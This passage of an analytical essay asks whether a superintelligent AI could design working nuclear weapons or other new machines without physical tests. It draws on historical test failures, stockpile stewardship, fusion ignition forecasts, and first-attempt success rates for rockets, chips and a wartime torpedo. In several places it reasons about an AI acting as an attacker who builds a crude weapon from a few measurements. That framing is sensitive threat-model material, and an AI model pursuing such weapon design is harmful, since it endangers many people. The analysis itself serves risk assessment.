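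Radioactive debris, or fallout, drifted over inhabited atolls. American forces evacuated more than 200 islanders, many of whom suffered burns and hair loss. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The faulty yield prediction was only part of the cause, since the commanders went ahead with the test after the wind forecast had worsened.

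Bravo's yield is the best-known error of the 1954 series, but it was not an isolated one:

| Test | Predicted yield (megatons) | Measured yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3 to 4 | 6.9 |
| Yankee | 8 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Only Nectar came within 50 per cent of its prediction. Romeo exceeded its prediction largely for the same reason as Bravo, so the failures were not all independent. The designers also knew their predictions were uncertain. They gave a range of 0.33 to 3.5 megatons for Koon, but its yield fell below even that.

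Koon failed for a different reason. Later analysis showed that radiation from one part of the device had heated another part too soon. The designers were familiar with the physics but had not allowed for it properly. They worked at Livermore, a new laboratory in California whose first two tests, in 1953, had also yielded far less than expected. The first should have yielded at least 1.5 kilotons but yielded 0.2.

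A superintelligence could have avoided the Koon error by doing a more complete calculation, since the relevant physics was already known. For Bravo, it could have worked out from the known masses of the nuclei that the missing reaction was possible, and it would probably have asked how often the reaction happened. To answer that, someone would have had to fire neutrons at lithium in a laboratory and count the products, which is far easier than exploding a bomb.

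### Side effects in 1962

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The weapon worked as planned, but its effects at a distance did not match the predictions.

The Starfish Prime nuclear test produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives electric currents through long wires. The pulse put out hundreds of street lights and disrupted telephones in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* says that scientists had predicted a pulse, but the real one was far larger.

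The Earth's magnetic field also trapped many of the electrons that the explosion released. They formed a radiation belt that was stronger and lasted longer than scientists had predicted, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*. The belt destroyed Telstar 1, the first satellite to relay live television, which was launched the day after the test. The American Physical Society reports that Starfish Prime damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, though other counts are six or seven.

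Known physics could explain both effects. The physicist Nicholas Christofilos predicted in 1957 that the Earth's field would trap electrons from a high explosion, and three small tests in 1958 confirmed this. Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos identified the main source of the pulse only after seeing measurements from the 1962 tests, but his explanation used physics that had been familiar for decades, so a better theorist could probably have found it in advance. Predicting how long the belt would last was harder, because that depended on conditions in space that satellites had only just begun to measure.

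### Faults in finished weapons

From late 1958 to 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing. American laboratories kept designing weapons, and seven new types entered service on the basis of earlier tests and calculation. When tests resumed, the laboratories realised that four of the 24 types then in service had problems that only more tests could resolve. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives an official account of these and later faults.

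The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, comes closest to a direct trial of calculation without nuclear tests. In 1959 two accidents with its explosive killed six people at Los Alamos, so the laboratory switched to a safer one. Because nuclear testing was paused, it relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident that they did not test the warhead immediately when the pause ended. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When they finally tested it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield, too little for the Army to use. Using that result, they produced a working redesign within three months.

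Other faults appeared as weapons aged. Tests of aged W45 and B43 weapons gave half the expected yield. Designers could easily calculate how fast the radioactive materials inside would decay, but they had misjudged how this would affect the explosion. The same mistake raised doubts about seven types of weapon, because their designs had so much in common. In the W47, a submarine missile warhead, corrosion jammed a safety mechanism, so a large and growing share of the warheads would have been duds. Inspectors could find that fault without a nuclear test, by examining samples.

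Nuclear tests continued to produce surprises after computers improved. The W80 cruise missile warhead was ready for service when its first stage produced only a small fraction of the expected yield in a low-temperature test. Earlier nuclear tests, computer models and non-nuclear experiments at low temperature had not revealed the problem. In 1987 the laboratories still could not reproduce the failure from first principles.

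Miller and colleagues, who were arguing against limits on testing, say that a third of the designs that entered service after 1958 needed further nuclear tests. But that third includes a weapon that the laboratory knowingly delivered with a simpler part than planned, and another that it changed to meet new safety rules. For one more, the only problem was a concern about safety in an accident. Six others had safety problems of this kind along with problems of ageing or reliability. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, concluded in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987) that these cases had little if any relevance to the weapons then in service. But he based that conclusion partly on the results of past tests, so the disagreement is little help in judging weapons that nobody has ever tested.

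### The record of success

Despite these failures, many bombs worked the first time. As early as October 1941, James Chadwick told American visitors that pure uranium-235, if anyone could make it, would have a 99 per cent chance of producing an explosion. Estimates of how much uranium this would take still varied widely, but the conclusion held for most of them.

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having exploded one of that type before. It yielded about 15 kilotons and killed tens of thousands of people. This is the clearest case of a new weapon that worked without a full test, although many experiments preceded it. Los Alamos had used four university accelerators to measure the properties of uranium and plutonium, and later experimented with the bomb material itself. According to the Department of Energy, field tests of prototypes in late 1944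 eased doubts about the design.

The implosion bomb was less certain, so Los Alamos tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, almost a year after it gave up Thin Man. The test, called Trinity, worked at the first attempt and yielded about 25 kilotons. The laboratory's theorists had expected 5 to 10, and guesses in its scientists' betting pool ranged from zero to 45. The first full-scale thermonuclear device, Mike, also worked at the first attempt, yielding 10.4 megatons in November 1952. Los Alamos had checked some of the physics it relied on with an explosion the year before.

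Other countries' first tests mostly succeeded too:

| Country | First test | Approximate yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 25 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 22 |
| Britain | 1952 | 25 |
| France | 1960 | 70 |
| China | 1964 | 22 |
| India | 1974 | 8 to 12 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 10 |
| North Korea | 2006 | less than 1 |

Seven clear successes out of eight is an impressive record for such a complicated device, but the eight were not independent. Soviet spies had obtained the American design, some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Pakistan reportedly had a Chinese design. Every country after the first also knew that a bomb was possible. An AI starting today would have the same advantages in designing an ordinary fission bomb, but fewer in designing a new kind of weapon.

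Before its first nuclear test, in 2006, North Korea reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons, but the yield was estimated at less than 1. North Korea had far better computers than Los Alamos had in 1945, and six decades of published physics. Outsiders do not know why the yield was so low, so the test is only weak evidence that calculation fell short. Britain's first attempt at a thermonuclear weapon, in May 1957, is more informative. Its designers knew that the Americans and Russians had succeeded, but not how, and they got about 0.3 megatons where they had hoped for 1. A British bomb exceeded 1 megaton that November, after more tests.

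Miller and colleagues confirm that American designers usually predicted the yield of a new device's first test well. They say this was because experienced people made or checked the predictions, and because most new devices were cautious variations on older ones, with wide margins for error. Surprises became more common when the designers reduced those margins to make a weapon lighter or safer, or tested it in extreme conditions. An attacker who didn't mind a large, crude weapon could keep the margins wide.

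Building a weapon that works is also easier than predicting its yield accurately. Trinity's yield was at least two and a half times what the theorists expected, and the test still counts as a success. So an AI would not need to predict a yield to within 10 per cent to build a devastating weapon. Thin Man, Koon and the W52 are more serious problems than Bravo for the claim about superintelligence, because those errors would have left an attacker with a weak weapon or none that worked.

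### Which surprises could more intelligence have prevented?

The table groups the main cases by cause, with a judgement about what a far better mind could have done with the data available at the time.

| Case | Cause | Could more intelligence have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium estimate, 1940 | Wrong data | Mostly, since published results exposed the error |
| Thin Man | Data from an unrepresentative sample | No, though it could have identified the risk |
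| Hanford reactor | Missing physics | No, though it could have identified the risk |
| Castle Bravo | Missing physics | Only with a laboratory measurement |
| Castle Koon | Known physics, incomplete calculation | Probably |
| Starfish Prime, pulse | Side effect nobody modelled properly | Probably |
| Starfish Prime, radiation belt | Side effect nobody modelled properly | Partly |
| W52 | Untested design change | Perhaps, with enough computing power |
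| W45 and B43 | Ageing | Perhaps |
| W47 | Ageing (corrosion) | Only by inspecting samples |

These judgements are rough, and hindsight makes some of the errors look easier to avoid than they were. But a superintelligence in 1944 or 1954 would probably have avoided several of the errors that very good physicists made.

In most of the cases where a superintelligence would have fallen short, it could have identified the danger but not calculated its size. At Hanford and with Thin Man, someone had named the danger in advance, but nobody could say how large it was. A superintelligence could have listed many more possible dangers, but it would have had the same difficulty with most of them. It could have left room for all of them, as DuPont's engineers did with the spare tubes at Hanford, but not every design has that much room. Thin Man did not, because no existing or planned bomber could have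 carried a version long enough to avoid the problem.

Measuring the missing numbers seldom required a full-scale test. Segrè's group needed only small samples of reactor-made plutonium, and a laboratory could have measured the reaction that Bravo's designers left out. Hanford was an exception because the xenon became noticeable only at high power. On this evidence, an AI designing a new weapon might need only a few well-chosen measurements, but making none would be a large risk.

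Physicists have since measured all these nuclear properties and published most of the results, so an AI today would not repeat the mistakes of 1944 and 1954. But an AI designing a weapon that used unfamiliar materials or processes would be in much the same position as Los Alamos in 1943, with some important numbers missing and others wrong.

Production faults are even harder to foresee. When Livermore rebuilt the W68, another submarine missile warhead, it replaced an explosive that was breaking down with one it had already tested in the same design. It also had to replace some other materials whose suppliers had gone out of business. The rebuilt warhead yielded less than predicted, though still enough for the Navy. Miller and colleagues could not say whether the explosive, the other materials or some combination caused the shortfall. They concluded that the yield had depended on some production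 detail that nobody had thought to specify. A superintelligence working from the same documents would not have had that detail either.

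## Can a new nuclear weapon be trusted without a test today?

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, code-named Divider, on 23 September 1992. Since then its laboratories have had to judge without nuclear tests whether ageing and rebuilt weapons would still work. They have also twice set out to design a new warhead that would enter service without a nuclear test. Their record gives some idea of how far experts trust simulation, and for which weapons.

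### Keeping old weapons without new explosions

At the height of the Cold War the United States exploded about one warhead a week, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). Testing stopped in 1992 under a nine-month moratorium, which later presidents extended. The defence act for fiscal year 1994 set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which the Department of Energy (2017) describes as a way to sustain the arsenal without explosive tests.

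The programme relies on supercomputer codes, laboratory experiments and the records of past tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) counts 1,054 tests, the last in 1992. The laboratory experiments stop short of a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical experiment, for example, researchers put plutonium under extreme pressure without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command assess whether the country needs a nuclear test, and so far they have concluded that it does not.

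George Miller, a former director of Livermore, was the lead author of the 1987 report that argued against limits on testing, but he now defends doing without tests in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025). He says that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", because there were never enough tests to cover all the conditions a weapon might meet. Most tests also differed from how the military would have used the weapon. Instruments measured the yield but rarely showed what had happened inside the device, so designers worked that out from simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

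Testing and calculation were therefore never as separate as people debating superintelligence suggest. But until the United States stopped testing in 1992, a test explosion could prove the experts wrong, as one did with the W52, and nothing has been able to do that since.

The laboratories now compare a weapon's margin with the uncertainty in their calculations. Suppose one stage must deliver at least 100 units of energy for the next to work. If the codes predict 130, give or take 10, the margin of 30 is three times the uncertainty. If the stage is unfamiliar and the uncertainty is 40, the same prediction gives little assurance.

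### Where old measurements enter the codes

The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains why designers never tried to calculate a weapon from fundamental laws alone. A kilogram of plutonium that fissions completely releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so a small error in modeling an early stage can become a large error in the yield. Even exascale computers such as Frontier cannot run a simulation that follows every relevant length and time scale.

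Measurements fill the gaps, including some that describe materials. For example, the simplest theory of a detonation uses the measured speed of the blast wave and conservation laws to calculate the pressure behind it. In gases the theory is often accurate to within 1 or 2 per cent, but the pressure can be off by 10 to 15 per cent. More detailed theories need chemical reaction rates, many of which are poorly known for solid explosives at high pressure.

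Other measurements come from nuclear tests. Early codes treated a weapon as perfectly symmetrical to save computing time, so designers had to calibrate the codes against test results. Designers often needed different adjustments for different tests of the same family of designs.

Calibrating a code to past tests can hide its mistakes for a long time. When Livermore first applied two-dimensional simulations to its tests in the 1960s, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists took about five decades to explain the discrepancy, and in the meantime the laboratory designed many weapons that worked. So a designer can succeed with a code that is wrong in some basic way, as long as the new weapon resembles those the code was adjusted to fit.

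The sources disagree about how much of this dependence remains. The National Academies found that the codes behind the current arsenal still rely heavily on calibration, are "not predictive" outside the range of their data, and may fail if a weapon ages or is manufactured differently. Miller says that supercomputers have become about ten million times more capable in 30 years, and that modern codes can match the tests of whole categories of warhead, often without much recalibration. These codes have also helped explain many of the old anomalies. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between older and newer codes. Outsiders can't easily settle the rest, because most of the evidence is secret.

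Miller considers the approach valid only while changes to a weapon are "well grounded" in the old test data and leave enough margin, and accepts that no single method can yet reproduce every past test. Similarly, the foreword to an earlier computing plan from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, warned that using calibrated codes to extrapolate was "certainly perilous".

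### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Even supporters of the test ban recognise that each rebuild may move an old warhead a little further from the tested version. The laboratories can't always copy the original parts exactly, as the W68 showed. Medalia (2009) explains in *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* that the laboratories avoid changing certain components because a change would require a nuclear test.

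Under the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which began in 2004, the laboratories argued that they could certify a new warhead without a test. They proposed to make up for the weaker evidence with a more forgiving design, which could be heavier than the Cold War warheads and have wider margins.

Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, submitted competing designs. According to the physicist David Hafemeister, the Los Alamos design was more creative but untested, while the Livermore design was cautious and backed by a past test. In March 2007, officials chose the Livermore design, which was closer to a past test, even though the programme was meant to show that the country could build a new warhead without testing.

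Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to review the plan. JASON said in its 2007 summary that "certification is not yet assured", the Arms Control Association reported. JASON asked for new experiments, better codes and a clearer understanding of how their results related to the old test data, according to Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reports that JASON also saw unresolved uncertainties in manufacturing and performance. The NNSA accepted JASON's call for more outside review and said it would consider the other recommendations as it developed its plan.

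JASON said that the laboratories had not yet shown that the warhead would work. It did not say that the warhead would fail, or that only a nuclear test could show whether it worked.

The government had asked for 88.8 million dollars for the Department of Energy's share of the work in fiscal 2008, according to *New Nuclear Weapons* (2007) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme as technically unjustified. Congress refused the money that year and the next, and the Obama administration ended the programme in 2009. Congress refused mainly because it wanted a new nuclear strategy before it paid for new warheads, so its refusal is little evidence of whether the design would have worked.

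### The W93 and the argument over new tests

The W93, a planned warhead for submarine missiles, has revived the question. The Washington Times (2024) reported that officials told Congress that year it would be the first new American warhead in 40 years and that they would build it without nuclear testing. But Los Alamos National Laboratory, which expects the warhead to enter service in the mid-2030s, says the design uses "previously tested nuclear components" with modern materials and manufacturing. The warhead as a whole is therefore new, but its nuclear components, the part that is hardest to predict, stay close to what was tested before.

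Engineers still test whatever they can. Exchange Monitor's *Sandia sounding rocket test yields data for W93 warhead development* describes a rocket flight that measured the forces and vibrations a warhead meets on its way to a target. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, wanted the data to improve its models about two years before the W93's first flight test, and nobody proposed replacing flight tests with simulations.

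In September 2025 Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued for a return to nuclear testing, comparing stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without ever flying them. Miller replied that the rebuilt weapons produced so far are no more new than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. This answer works well for those weapons but less well for the W93, and Miller accepts that the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from any they have tested.

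On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War (formerly Defense) to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy conducts such tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

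In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed specialists who expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. This argument assumes that designers still learn things from explosions that they do not learn from computers. If simulation could fully replace tests, America's rivals would learn little from testing, and the American archive of 1,054 explosions would be a much smaller advantage.

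On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to help the United States detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the explosion to allegations that China tests in secret using decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground space. A few days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that Washington was seeking an arrangement for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

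### A forecast that failed

Nobody has exploded a new American warhead since 1992, so the public record can't show how well modern codes would predict such an explosion. The nearest substitute is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which the government built partly for stockpile stewardship. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, creating X-rays that crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen until the nuclei fuse. Ignition usually means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

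A two-year campaign aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) reports that the best codes had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least come close enough to show strong self-heating. The laser worked very well, but the capsules did not behave as the codes predicted. A combined measure of yield and compression, which should have reached 1, was 0.1. To match the capsules' motion, modellers had to change the calculated X-ray drive by up to 60 per cent, though a better description of the capsule material later cut this to about 20 per cent.

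According to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, Steven Koonin, a former energy official who had led earlier reviews, said the best shots gave only 20 per cent of the predicted yield even after such adjustments. The campaign ended without ignition. Crandall also notes that the codes had become of limited use for choosing the next experiments, so their errors made the experimental programme less efficient.

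Later work showed how much small details mattered. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an analysis that Daniel Clark's group made of a March 2012 shot. The table gives the number of neutrons, which measures how much fusion took place.

| Case | Neutrons |
|---|---|
| Simulation of a perfectly symmetrical capsule | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
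| Same, with uneven X-rays | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Same, with only the membrane holding the capsule | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Three-dimensional simulation with all the known flaws | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measured | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The ideal capsule would have produced almost 80 times as many neutrons as the real one. The very thin plastic membrane holding the capsule in place was alone enough to cut the yield to a fifteenth. When the modellers included all the flaws in three dimensions, their result was only about 40 per cent too high.

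This supports the case for simulation, because it suggests that most of the necessary physics was already in the code. But Clark's group ran the calculation after the shot, when measurements had shown where to look. A superintelligence might have thought of the membrane in advance, but it would also have needed to know how uneven the X-rays were. In 2012 modellers could not predict the X-ray drive with reasonable accuracy.

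### A forecast that succeeded

On 8 August 2021, a shot using 1.9 megajoules of laser light released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy. The team repeated the shot with the same design and got very different results, because the design was extremely sensitive to flaws in the capsule and variations in the laser. The repeats were disappointing but valuable, because they showed how much the outcome could vary without any change to the design.

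Kustowski and colleagues describe how the modelling team used measurements from real shots. The team ran about 30,000 simulations with varying flaws, such as uneven X-rays and capsule material mixing into the fuel, and trained a neural network to imitate the results quickly. It then used the network to work out which combinations of flaws would explain the measurements from each shot. This took about a million evaluations, far too many for the full simulation. Combining the results from all the shots gave a statistical picture of what tends to go wrong.

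For a new design with a thicker capsule and 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, the team ran a few dozen more simulations and retrained the network on them. The team then applied the flaws learned from earlier shots to get a range of likely yields and a probability of ignition.

Published accounts give different odds of ignition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* says the team showed managers a figure just over 50 per cent a few days before the shot. It gives 50.2 per cent for the new design and 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design, while Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 per cent. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70 per cent for the new design. According to Gizmodo's *Scientists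 Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, later changes to the model's physics raised the odds from about 50 per cent to 70, so the managers saw the earlier, lower figure.

On 5 December 2022 the shot released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times the laser energy. One success can't confirm a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of success, since it would fit a forecast of 30 or 90 per cent nearly as well. The predicted yield is better evidence, because the team had expected two to three times the 2021 record and got 2.3 times. Kustowski and colleagues also report that later shots with the same laser energy agreed with the predictions.

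Yields have risen a long way since then:

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The 2025 shot used a design that had previously yielded only 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. The two yields differed by about 70 per cent, and a simulation based only on the design could not have predicted the difference.

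John Lindl, who reviewed the decade's work with a large team, attributes ignition to better measurements, smoother and more uniform capsules, and more laser energy as well as better calculation, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). The National Ignition Facility now supports weapons work directly, and Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) reports its first experiment to use fusion yield for modernising the stockpile.

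### Physics, codes or caution?

Experts trust simulation most for designs close to ones that have been tested, partly because institutions are cautious. A government that certifies a warhead must be confident that hundreds of copies will work after decades in storage and in all kinds of conditions. An attacker with one device might accept even odds that it works. So the replacement warhead could have had a good chance of working the first time, even though JASON judged that its certification was "not yet assured."

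Schneider says the laboratories now have a stake in stewardship and that certification has become "quasi-political". In 1987, Livermore's weapons designers had a stake in testing. Miller has defended the laboratory's main programme in both periods, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits rather than on his authority. One of those arguments, that computers and measurements have improved enormously since 1987, is clearly true.

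Caution doesn't explain what happened at the ignition facility, though. Nobody there had to certify anything, and the codes were far too optimistic. Limitations in the codes explain much of that failure. The National Academies say that the processes in a weapon all rest on established theory, and that the hard part is computing how they interact over a huge range of sizes and times. A superintelligence could probably write much better codes that would stay accurate further from the old tests.

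Some of the difficulty would remain, because both kinds of device amplify small differences in how they are made. The ignition facility is an extreme case because its lasers deliver only about as much energy as half a kilogram of TNT, so its designers had much less energy to spare than a weapon designer might.

A designer also has to know how wrong a prediction might be. In 2012 there was no reliable way to tell from the ignition codes that their predictions were about to fail. Ten years later the modelling team could estimate the probability of success reasonably well, largely because it had seen the same design's results vary across several experiments. An AI planning a single attempt with a new kind of device would have no repeated experiments to learn from, so it would have to guess how common and how large each flaw was.

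## How often do new machines work the first time?

Nuclear weapons are a small sample, and much of the evidence about them is secret. Rockets and computer chips are larger samples of complicated new machines. Their designers also simulate heavily before building, and have strong reasons to want the first one to work.

### New rockets

*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) covers the first two flights of each new American rocket between 1980 and 2017. It leaves out developers with fewer than five successful launches and treats a rocket as new if it had a significant change, such as a different engine or upper stage. Of the 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 10 per cent.

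Rockets that were new from the ground up did much worse. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) covers "brand new" rockets from all countries since 1990, though a few of them look more like new versions of older ones:

| Flight | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| Second | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Third | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 | 8% |

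Eight of the 12 first flights in the 1990s failed, compared with three of the 10 from 2000 to 2013. With so few flights, the difference could be due to chance. In early 2025, Blue Origin's New Glenn succeeded on its first launch, while Isar Aerospace's Spectrum failed shortly after liftoff, according to Payload's *Q1 2025 Global Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* (2025).

The gap between 10 and 50 per cent suggests that experience and reused parts matter a lot, although the two counts also cover different countries and periods.

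Cross and Vesely argue that NASA's standard risk calculations are too optimistic about early flights because they describe a mature rocket, after flights have exposed its design errors and faulty installation. For a hypothetical new rocket with five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid boosters, they combined the past failure rates of each kind of part and got a 13.4 per cent chance of failure on the first flight. One successful flight cuts the estimate to 7 per cent, and ten cut it to 1.3 per cent.

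A developer who found and corrected every hidden fault on the ground might start with a failure rate of 1.3 per cent. That figure is an assumption, but a reasonable guess at the best a superintelligence could do with a conventional rocket. New technologies may fail in ways that nobody has seen before.

### New chips

First-silicon success is the share of chip projects whose first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. The usual figures come from a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens. Siemens sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits if companies worry about failure.

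The rate was about 30 per cent for two decades and fell to 24 per cent in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*. It was 14 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in the newest edition, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

Part of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may not be real, because the survey's recruitment method changed, as Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains. The 2024 and 2026 editions used the same method, but the 2026 sample had only 320 people working on chips of this kind, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many participants also worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complicated.

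A chip's first version is seldom useless, even when it has to be corrected. One faulty function can be enough to make a company fix the design and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin. The survey therefore measures how often a chip's first version is good enough to sell, which is a stricter standard than whether it works at all. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, cites an executive at the design-software company Synopsys as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

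Most first versions of chips need changes, even though engineers simulate chips more thoroughly than almost any other product. That counts against the idea that new machines will work the first time. The rules of digital logic are exact, and simulating them involves no chaos or unknown forces. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, says in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that 60 to 70 per cent of the engineering effort in a chip project belongs in verifying the design.

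They are an equally strong challenge to the view that only experiments can supply what a designer lacks. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, and many begin with a specification that someone changed, misread or left incomplete. A better reasoner could catch these errors without a laboratory. Engineers can already prove mathematically that a design has a stated property for every possible input, and AI's recent success with computer-checked proofs suggests that AI could greatly extend what engineers can prove.

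Proof and simulation can still miss faults. A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a product can fail when its hardware, software and power supply interact in real use, even if every block of the chip is correct and every proof passes. Simulating that much activity is slow. An emulator, special hardware that imitates a chip before anyone makes it, typically runs about a million steps a second, so it needs about 33 hours to do what a chip running 2 billion steps a second does in one minute.

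Other faults are physical. Siemens found that respins to tune analogue circuits, which use continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, rose sharply in 2020 and were still at the higher level in 2022.

AI has not reversed the decline so far. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of participants in 2026 had moved beyond trials in using AI to check designs, but only 9 per cent described it as broadly integrated into their work. Chips also became more complicated over the same period, so the falling success rate doesn't show that AI is unhelpful.

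### A torpedo with three faults

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Each one cost about 10,000 dollars, nearly as much as a fighter plane without its engine, so the navy tried not to destroy any. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017) says that the navy never tested a production torpedo against a real target before the war. In practice shots, torpedoes with dummy warheads passed under the target ship. The navy counted this as a success because a secret magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the real warhead beneath the hull.

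The first fault was that the torpedoes ran about 3 metres too deep, partly because real warheads were heavier than the dummies. The other cause, according to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, was that the depth control measured water pressure near the tail, where the flow past a fast torpedo lowers it. The low reading matched a shallower depth, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down.

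Engineers checked the depth with a recorder in the practice warhead, but the flow lowered the pressure there by almost the same amount, so both instruments gave nearly the same wrong depth. The recorder was accurate in still water, where engineers calibrated it. At 45 knots, the oncoming water presses on the nose as hard as 27 metres of depth would, so an error of a ninth of that pressure is enough to explain the 3 metres.

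*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the navy's Bureau of Ordnance, describes a warning from a 1938 exercise, when many practice torpedoes surfaced with mud on their heads in water 27 metres deep. The officer whom the bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In June 1942, after the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, submariners fired some through fishing nets and measured for themselves how deep they ran. The bureau accepted the result that August.

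Correcting the depth exposed the second fault, because the magnetic exploders now came close enough to their targets to go off too early. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 per cent of their torpedoes, while the bureau put it at no more than 2 per cent. The exploder responded to a ship's disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field. That field points steeply downwards in Rhode Island, where the navy did its testing, but is nearly level close to the equator, so a ship produces a different signal in each place. The bureau had blown up one old submarine with the exploder in 1926 and did not repeat the test before the war.

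In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet switched the magnetic feature off and relied on direct hits, which revealed the third fault. The contact mechanism had worked well at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3. Because the force of an impact rises with the square of the speed, the Mark 14 hit with about 1.9 times the force. This could bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism, most often when the torpedo hit squarely. That July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. Submariners then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and took apart one that had failed to explode. They solved the problem by making the mechanism's moving part lighter.

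A superintelligence could probably have found all three faults by reasoning. The necessary theory of flowing water was available in the 1930s, scientists had mapped the Earth's magnetic field, and the impact force can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. But it would have had to distrust the test logs that came with every torpedo, which recorded the right depth.

### The Shuttle's body flap

NASA developed the Space Shuttle more carefully. Young, Underwood and colleagues, in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, count 46,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests. NASA had decided to put a crew on the first orbital flight, so people's lives depended on the aerodynamic predictions, which were excellent for most of the flight.

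The main exception came early in the return from orbit, in April 1981. The nose pitched up more than expected. To keep the craft at the right angle, the body flap, a panel under the engines, had to deflect about 16 degrees, twice the predicted amount. The flap could deflect up to 22.5 degrees, so the crew still had control.

*Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) traced the error to wind tunnels whose air was too cool for its molecules to break apart. At 24 times the speed of sound, the air in front of the Shuttle becomes hot enough for this to happen. This changes how the air responds to compression and lowers the pressure under the rear of the craft, which lets the tail drop. Brauckmann and colleagues reproduced the effect in a tunnel filled with a heavy gas that responds to compression more like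 very hot air.

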